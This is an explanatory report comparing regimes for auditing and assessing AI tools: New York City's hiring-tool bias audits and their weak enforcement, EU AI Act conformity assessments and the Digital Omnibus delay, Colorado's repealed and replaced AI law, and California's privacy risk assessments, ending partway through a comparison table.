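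By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The method deliberately assumes an extreme and unlikely case, in which all the missing applicants come from one group. If they instead had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits had little to do with real hiring. When an employer has too few past applicants, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the result if that employer contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. As with SOC 2, one audit can then serve many customers, but people reading the results on an employer's website often cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer.

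### What auditors can see

The employer has to produce an audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to them. An auditor can calculate selection rates without them, but would struggle to explain why a ratio is low or whether changing the tool would fix it. Gerchick and colleagues report that many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study in 2024 described trouble getting the data they needed.

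The rules do little to define what auditors are entitled to. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A careful auditor can therefore do more than the minimum, but a client who wants only the minimum can find an auditor willing to provide it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to automate compliance with the law, and report that data reliability was one of the problems they met.

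### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

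In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that performs these bias audits, Timko and Schmidt add that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has proved these 17 breaches, and several may involve the same company. Even so, the gap suggests that the city's reviewers did not check carefully. They had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

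All 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so they had at least published something. The comparison therefore does not cover employers that published no audit. The city relied mostly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested that system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

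The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had restricted it to acting mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

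### Why so few audits are public

The narrow definition probably accounts for some of the missing audits. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. These were the employers' own judgments, and some employers seem to misunderstand the test. Several posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

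Other employers have stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found more employers doing the same. This is legal, but whether it helps applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

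Relying on complaints makes it easier for employers to ignore the law. The city asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

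Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. If they are right, employers were probably publishing mainly good results, since only nine of the 386 published ratios were low. But over half of the public audits were later found to contain a low ratio, so many employers do publish them. Employers probably withhold some audits because of legal risk, but nobody knows how many.

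### Enforcement in 2026

In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed the same basic duties: the yearly audit, its publication and the notices. But the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in a speech that autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

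This should lead to more published audits if weak enforcement has been the main obstacle, but it will make little difference if most employers fall outside the definition. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, which could also count how many employers use them.

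## The European Union's conformity assessments

The European Union's AI Act will put most of the duty to have hiring tools checked on the companies that build them, whereas New York City put it on employers. The Act borrows its method from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, it must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

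These requirements are not yet compulsory. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

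### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if EU law requires a third party to assess that product.

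A provider may decide that a system covered by the Annex III list is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only sorts files into folders. The provider must document this judgment and register the system, but does not need prior approval. The hiring tool from the earlier examples does not qualify for this exemption because it scores individual people, and the Act always treats such profiling in a listed area as high-risk.

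The AI Act classifies a tool mainly by the purpose its provider intends for it, so software sold to screen job applicants is covered whoever buys it. Under New York's law, coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score.

### What the provider has to show

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and use suitable data to train and test it. The system must log events automatically, come with instructions for deployers and allow people to oversee it. It must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level.

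Legal requirements that use words like "appropriate" leave a lot open, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance in some other way, without the presumption. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not carry this presumption.

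Two sets of documents support the provider's claim that it complies. The technical documentation describes one AI system, including its design, data, test results and known limits. The quality management system sets out who at the company is responsible for compliance, how staff test new versions, and how the company collects and acts on reports of problems after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

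When the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the system complies. It then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. If an outside assessor was involved, the assessor's identification number follows the marking. The marking is otherwise the same, and few buyers are likely to notice when the number is missing.

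### A CV-screening tool assessed by its own provider

For the hiring tool, the provider must use the procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. It has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation and judges whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

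Suppose the documentation says that engineers test every release for bias against women and ethnic minorities. In the third step, the provider would check that its engineers do this. It might find that it has no data on applicants' ethnicity, a gap that also weakened many of New York's audits. The Omnibus lets providers process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

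The Act requires the provider to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take suitable measures against them, but it sets no threshold for bias comparable to the four-fifths rule. The provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A careful company and a careless one could therefore both judge the risk acceptable and sign the same kind of declaration, even if their tools were very different.

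The provider then enters the tool in an EU database. The public can see the declaration there but not the technical documentation, so an applicant will learn less about how the tool treats women than from a New York audit summary, which includes selection rates. The main outside check on the hiring tool is the threat of inspection after sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

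A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose, requires a new assessment. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. But in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise internal control for assessing the quality management system only once. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside checking, but their point is hard to dismiss because Annex VI has nothing like the yearly surveillance audits of ISO/IEC 27001.

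In assurance terms, internal control is a first-party check followed by a declaration. The provider may also hire an auditor, but the Act gives the auditor's opinion no special status.

### When a face-recognition system needs a notified body

Biometrics is the only one of the eight areas in which the Act can require an outside assessor. A system that picks out known shoplifters as they walk past a camera, for example, is a remote biometric identification system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's definition of such a system as one that identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a reference database. A phone that checks whether its owner is holding it does not meet this definition, because it only verifies a claimed identity.

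According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the company may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements for high-risk systems. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The company must use one if it has applied the standards only in part, or if no such standards exist and the Commission has not issued "common specifications" to replace them. If the Official Journal has listed a standard with a restriction, the company needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

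As of October 2026, the company could not have chosen to assess itself. The only harmonised standard published by then covered quality management, which the Act treats separately from the requirements for the system itself. If the remaining standards are published before December 2027, the company can apply them and assess itself. In this case, the standards would reduce demand for outside assessment, even though many people see them as a condition for doing it well.

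The company may choose any notified body and pays for the assessment, much as a cloud provider chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor. It must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, so it cannot apply to several at once and use the most favorable result. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

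The Omnibus adds another exception. The Commission is responsible for the assessment if a developer builds such a system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform, a category already subject to audits under the Digital Services Act. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and the provider pays. This removes some of the auditor's incentive to please the provider, though probably for very few systems.

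### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the notified-body procedure. The notified body first decides whether the provider's quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the provider's training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

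A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only if it makes a reasoned request and has already exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance. An assessor of the shoplifting system could probably learn most of what it needs by running photographs through the system and counting false matches for different groups, but it might need the model itself to find out why the false matches happen.

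If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for a system like this can last up to four years. If it fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system during these audits. It must also assess any planned change that could affect compliance.

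This procedure gives the notified body much more access than New York's bias audit gives an auditor, and unlike that audit, it requires a verdict. The notified body can assess documents, controls and the system's behaviour. Whether the risk is acceptable is harder to assess, because the Act lets the provider set the threshold and gives the notified body little to judge that threshold against.

### AI inside regulated products

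Software that looks for tumours in X-rays is a medical device, and medical-device law already requires a notified body to assess most software of this kind. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment rather than requiring a separate one. Similar arrangements apply under ten other product laws, including those for toys, lifts and pressure equipment.

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures in these laws and found that many suit AI poorly. Legislators designed them for physical goods, and some don't cover how the manufacturer is organised. An inspector can learn a lot about a lift by taking it apart, but an AI model's accuracy may decline as hospitals change their scanners. The manufacturer has to watch for that decline, so an assessor has to examine the organisation as well as the product.

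The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have added a check of the quality management system, but Jacobs and colleagues warned that it would also have deleted the clauses on testing and data. An assessor could then have examined the organisation without examining the AI. The final law delayed the assessments for these products but made them more thorough. It requires an assessment and follow-up surveillance of the quality system, and it keeps the notified body's rights to data, further tests and, if necessary, the model.

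The reach of conformity assessments has also narrowed in other ways. An AI feature used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Manufacturers that could already avoid a third-party assessment by following harmonised standards can still do so, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

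One gap Jacobs and colleagues found comes from the Act's definition of high-risk AI. Medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices, even dangerous ones, from third-party assessment. AI in an exempt device therefore does not count as high-risk under the product route, so the manufacturer avoids both the outside check and the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
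|---|---|---|
| CV screening, exam marking, credit scoring and other uses in seven of the eight listed areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body, or a public authority for police and border uses | 2 December 2027 |
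| AI in a medical device, lift, toy or similar product | Usually the notified body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

Most stand-alone high-risk systems will therefore reach the market without any outside assessment. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control is working and whether enough notified bodies are available.

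Vietnam has adopted a similar design. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Providers can generally assess their own, but systems on a list drawn up by the prime minister need a certificate from an outside body.

### Fundamental-rights impact assessments

The AI Act also requires some deployers to assess risks. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses high-risk AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must write down:

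- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

This can reveal problems that the provider could not have foreseen. The maker of the hiring tool does not know that a particular city council gets many applications from refugees whose qualifications the tool may not recognise, but the council knows this or could find out.

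But an ordinary private employer that uses the same tool to hire its own staff does not have to do this assessment. New York's law has no exception for private employers.

The deployer writes the assessment and sends the results to the market surveillance authority. No independent party has to verify it, and deployers may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. The Omnibus lets them cite or copy the relevant parts of a data-protection impact assessment, and requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, which may be automated. This saves duplicate work but also makes it easier to fill in the form without thinking. The duty will start to apply with the other high-risk rules, so there is no record yet of what deployers write.

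### External evaluators for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under different rules and do not need a conformity assessment. The Act requires providers of the most capable ones, which it describes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate their models and try to break their safeguards. It does not explicitly require outsiders to take part.

The Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, goes further by committing companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open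 for 20 business days. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model for further study.

These commitments concern behaviour, so they are more demanding than a check of paperwork. But signing is voluntary, and the company chooses the evaluators. Companies are also excused from outside testing if they search for evaluators and find none, so a shortage of evaluators would exempt them.

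The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not give companies a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

### Why the EU moved the dates

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the system for appointing assessors. According to the European Union, these together had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

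In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline lists one standard, on quality management, as finished by October 2026 and the rest as still in development.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and appoint notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Hanane Taidi, who heads the assessors' trade body TIC Council, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that until the national structures exist, countries cannot notify any assessors and "the system cannot fully function."

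A provider that sells the hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without a conformity assessment, unless its design changes significantly. Software companies revise their products often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon, but the rule also gives them a reason to put off significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

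### The supply of assessors

An assessor needs a government's approval before it can act as a notified body under the AI Act. Accreditation is usually a step towards this, but a national authority must still designate the assessor and notify the Commission and the other member states. Without designation, even an accredited laboratory cannot issue the certificates that the Act requires.

In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI: remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation. DEKRA called itself the first certification body accredited for such systems under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described it as the first "officially authorized" to conduct these assessments, but DEKRA had announced an accreditation,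 not a designation. The announcement shows that at least one large firm is preparing for this market, but does not show that a provider could already get a certificate from it.

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned after the deal on the Omnibus that designation procedures under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. Its members would then have until August 2028 to gain designation and assess all the devices that need it. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if policy does not change. Its members would like an easier path to designation, but they also know from earlier product laws how long the process takes.

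The final Omnibus lets assessors already designated under medical-device law seek designation under the AI Act through a single application, where medical-device law provides for one, and submit documents from their earlier designation. They may also assess AI in medical devices before they are designated under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

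However, the law's preamble describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products take effect. It can help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but unless national authorities designate assessors quickly, it may do little for those that wait until the deadline.

Designation is also limited to the kinds of AI that an applicant says it can assess, which it must specify using a new set of codes. For the shoplifting system, the relevant codes would be those for remote biometric identification and for AI that processes images and video. A count of notified bodies could therefore overstate the supply, since some may not cover a given provider's technology.

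### The dispute over the delay

Critics of the delay disagree about what is wrong with it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time without fixing this. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the Commission's proposal for the opposite reason. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, told Euronews that the proposal amounted to deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of large technology companies.

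The EU defends the delay by arguing that enforcing the rules on time would have raised costs without good reason, because companies would have had to prove compliance before anyone had settled how to do so. A company might have built its own testing procedure in 2026 and then rebuilt it when the standards came out.

Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* weakens part of this argument. Standards make compliance easier, but they are voluntary and the Act can apply without them. The Act cannot work without national enforcement, so Caroli considers the member states' delays the more serious problem.

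The strength of the case for delay depends on the kind of system. Because the standards were missing, a company selling face recognition would have needed a notified body in August 2026 to put a new system on the market lawfully. Makers of medical AI faced a similar risk a year later. The provider of a hiring tool never needed a notified body and could have assessed its own tool without harmonised standards, though at greater expense and with less legal certainty. The shortage of assessors therefore does not explain the delay for the seven areas that rely on internal control. There, the case for delay depends on late standards and unprepared regulators.

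Raposo's term "cosmetic" fairly describes the change for the hiring tool, whose provider will do much the same self-assessment 16 months later. It fits medical AI less well, since the Omnibus changed what the assessor must examine. The extra time will be useful if the standards bodies finish their work and the member states appoint assessors before the new dates, which the law fixes regardless of their progress.

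## Risk assessments by companies that use AI: Colorado and California

Colorado is the clearest evidence against a steady rise in mandatory AI risk assessments. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, which would have required companies to assess their systems every year. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, before any company had to write an assessment, replaced it with one that doesn't require them.

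Since January 2026, by contrast, California's privacy regulations have required companies to assess certain uses of personal data, including some automated decisions. Colorado would have required assessments from organisations that use AI tools, as the EU does with its fundamental-rights assessments. California's rules cover those organisations and some companies that build the tools.

### What Colorado's 2024 act required

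Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. "Reasonable care" is a flexible standard, so a company may not know whether it has met the standard until someone takes it to court. To give deployers some certainty, the act required courts to presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if it followed the act's other provisions, unless the state's attorney general showed otherwise.

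One of those requirements was a risk-management programme setting out the principles, processes and staff that the deployer used to find and reduce discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. Each assessment had to cover, among other things:

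- the system's purpose, benefits and context of use;
- any known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about them;
- the data the system processed and the outputs it produced;
- the measures used to judge its performance, and its known limitations;
- how the deployer monitored it after deployment.

A deployer could pay a contractor to write the assessment, but nobody independent had to verify it. The attorney general could demand a copy, which the act exempted from the state's open-records law. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

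Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave consumers any comparable assessment the developer had supplied.

### From delay to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but urged legislators in his signing letter to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reports. He objected to what he called a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

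Attempts to amend the act failed in 2025. At a special session that August, legislators settled for delaying its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) explains.

The federal government then joined the opposition. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the act as "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with national policy, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued, arguing that parts of the act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

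Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the resulting court order to 27 April and calls it a temporary restraining order. Davis Wright Tremaine says the order resulted from a joint motion by Weiser and xAI, so it is not evidence that a judge thought the act unconstitutional.

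Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to take effect. Both houses had passed it by overwhelming majorities. Federal pressure cannot fully explain the replacement, because the governor's objections and the failed amendments came before the executive order and the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have made legislators act faster.

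The court's order could also affect the new law, because it bars enforcement of any replacement passed in the same session until 14 days after a ruling on a further motion that xAI planned to file. In November 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the date by which companies must comply.

### What Colorado requires from 2027

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining provisions are mostly disclosures and rights for individuals.

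Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to tell people before it uses a covered tool to influence an important decision about them. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data.

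The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the tool, but the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". For at least three years, companies must keep records that demonstrate compliance.

Marmor and colleagues point out that the new law also covers tools that follow fixed rules, whereas the 2024 act covered only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Colorado may therefore regulate more software than it had planned, while requiring much less of the companies that use it.

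These rights can help someone who was assessed using the wrong data. They are much less useful for finding discrimination, because one rejected applicant cannot tell whether the tool rejects other members of the same group unusually often. Finding that out means comparing groups, which the new law does not require anyone to do. The law also drops developers' duty to document how they tested for discrimination before sale.

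Companies still have some reason to run such tests. Colorado's existing discrimination laws continue to apply, and the new law requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's responsibility. It also voids most contract terms that would make one of them cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination. But a written record of a low impact ratio can also help someone suing the company, as New York's employers found.

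Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before going to court. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That may be enough to answer some complaints, but it will not pay for many investigations.

### The arguments over the repeal

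Polis called the new law "a model for the rest of the country" and said that replacing the 2024 act would boost innovation and entrepreneurship, according to 710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm alert, reports that many in the technology industry had expected companies to avoid Colorado because of the act. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* notes that school districts also found the act too burdensome.

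The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that individuals cannot sue under the new law, and that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt from the remaining duties. For example, insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, and most health-care organisations are exempt except when they make employment decisions.

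The complaint about burden is stronger against the duty of care than against the impact assessment. A company could have used one assessment for several similar systems, or reused one written for another law, and would have had to include only information reasonably available to it. An open-ended duty to prevent discrimination is harder to budget for. Legislators could have kept the assessment without the duty, though companies would then have lost the main legal benefit of doing it well.

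EPIC's case also has a weakness, because no independent party would have checked the assessments and the public would not have seen most of them. A company could therefore have filled in the form without learning much. The act never took effect, so there is no evidence about whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination.

Businesses are also unhappy with the replacement. On 6 October 2026, the attorney general's office published draft rules for it that kept the January start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The office had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw says would not bind it later.

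Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

### What California requires

California's duty comes from privacy law, so the use of personal data triggers an assessment. The state approved the rules on 23 September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Understanding the CCPA's New Risk Assessment Requirements* (2025), and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, but not to government bodies or most non-profits.

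The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) list six activities that require a risk assessment:

1. selling or sharing personal information;
2. processing sensitive personal information, such as Social Security numbers, health data or precise location;
3. using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about someone;
4. using automated processing to infer traits such as ability or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers;
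5. using automated processing to infer such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive place, such as a clinic or a church;
6. using personal information to train automated technology for significant decisions, or to train certain systems that identify or profile people, such as facial recognition.

Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. California's definition of automated decision-making technology is much narrower than Colorado's, because it covers only tools that a business uses without human involvement. Under the regulations, a human is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A tool is therefore still covered if an employee approves every recommendation without reading the file.

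In the assessment, the business must identify a specific purpose, the personal information it needs, how it will collect and use it, how long it will keep the information, roughly how many people it will affect, and which suppliers will receive the data. For automated decisions, it must also explain the tool's logic, including any assumptions or limitations, and how it will use the output. It then sets out its planned safeguards and records whether it will go ahead.

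The central step in an assessment is to decide whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits to them, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The regulations don't accept generic benefits such as "improving our service". The stated goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks are greater. But the regulations give no scale for comparing, say, an hour of saved staff time with a wrongful rejection, and they leave the comparison to the business that wants to use the tool.

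The business must identify the benefits and negative impacts, but it does not have to include them in its formal risk assessment report. The report must include the purpose, the data, the safeguards and the decision to proceed. A regulator who reads it may therefore see the decision without seeing the benefits and negative impacts that the business weighed.

Someone with the authority to help decide whether to go ahead must review and approve the assessment. Later, a member of the executive management team sends the agency a summary and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true. The summary gives the number of assessments, the activities they covered and the categories of personal information involved. It does not include the assessment reports themselves, but the agency or the state's attorney general can demand them at any time, and the business then has 30 days to hand them over.

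| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess an activity that begins on or after 1 January 2026 | Before it begins |
| Assess an activity that began earlier and continues | 31 December 2027 |
| File the summary for assessments done in 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| File the summary for assessments done in later years | 1 April of the following year |
| Update an assessment after a material change | As soon as feasible, and within 45 days |
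| Review an assessment if nothing has changed | At least every three years |

California's regulations allow but do not require a business to consult outside experts or consumer groups on its risk assessment. By contrast, businesses that handle a lot of personal data will have to commission a yearly cybersecurity audit from a qualified, independent auditor, with the first reports due in April 2028. The auditor may be an employee, but must be free of influence from the business and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The regulations have no similar requirement for risk assessments.

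### A landlord's tenant-scoring tool

Suppose a company with 200 employees owns several thousand apartments in each state. It buys a tool that scores prospective tenants from 0 to 100 based on their credit reports, income and eviction records. The company rejects most people who score below 60.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required the landlord to write an impact assessment every year. If the landlord could have foreseen that using eviction records would lead to unlawful discrimination against Black applicants, it would have had to state this in the assessment and describe what it had done about it. The attorney general could have asked to read the assessment.

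Under the replacement law, the landlord does not have to write this analysis. It posts a notice that it uses a scoring tool. When the score contributes to a rejection, it explains the tool's role and tells the applicant how to respond. If the eviction record belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can have it corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the rejection. The applicant cannot demand a correction to the score itself, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right of correction.

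In California, the landlord's duties depend on what its staff do with the score. If the software by itself rejects every applicant who scores below 60, the landlord is using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision and needs a risk assessment. In the assessment, the landlord must explain how the tool turns a credit report into a score and where that logic may fail. If the vendor trained the tool on personal information, the vendor must give the landlord any facts it has that are necessary for the assessment. The regulations list discrimination as one example of a harm that a business "may consider", so California does not require the analysis of discrimination that Colorado's 2024 act did.

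If a leasing agent reads each file, understands the score and can overrule it, the tool no longer counts as automated decision-making technology in California. Colorado's law would still cover it if the score affects the outcome. The landlord probably needs a California risk assessment anyway, because landlords often ask applicants for a Social Security number, which is sensitive information. But with a human reviewer, the landlord does not have to explain the tool's logic or how the score is used, which is the part of the assessment that deals most directly with the AI.

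| | Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Colorado from 2027 | California, if the tool decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
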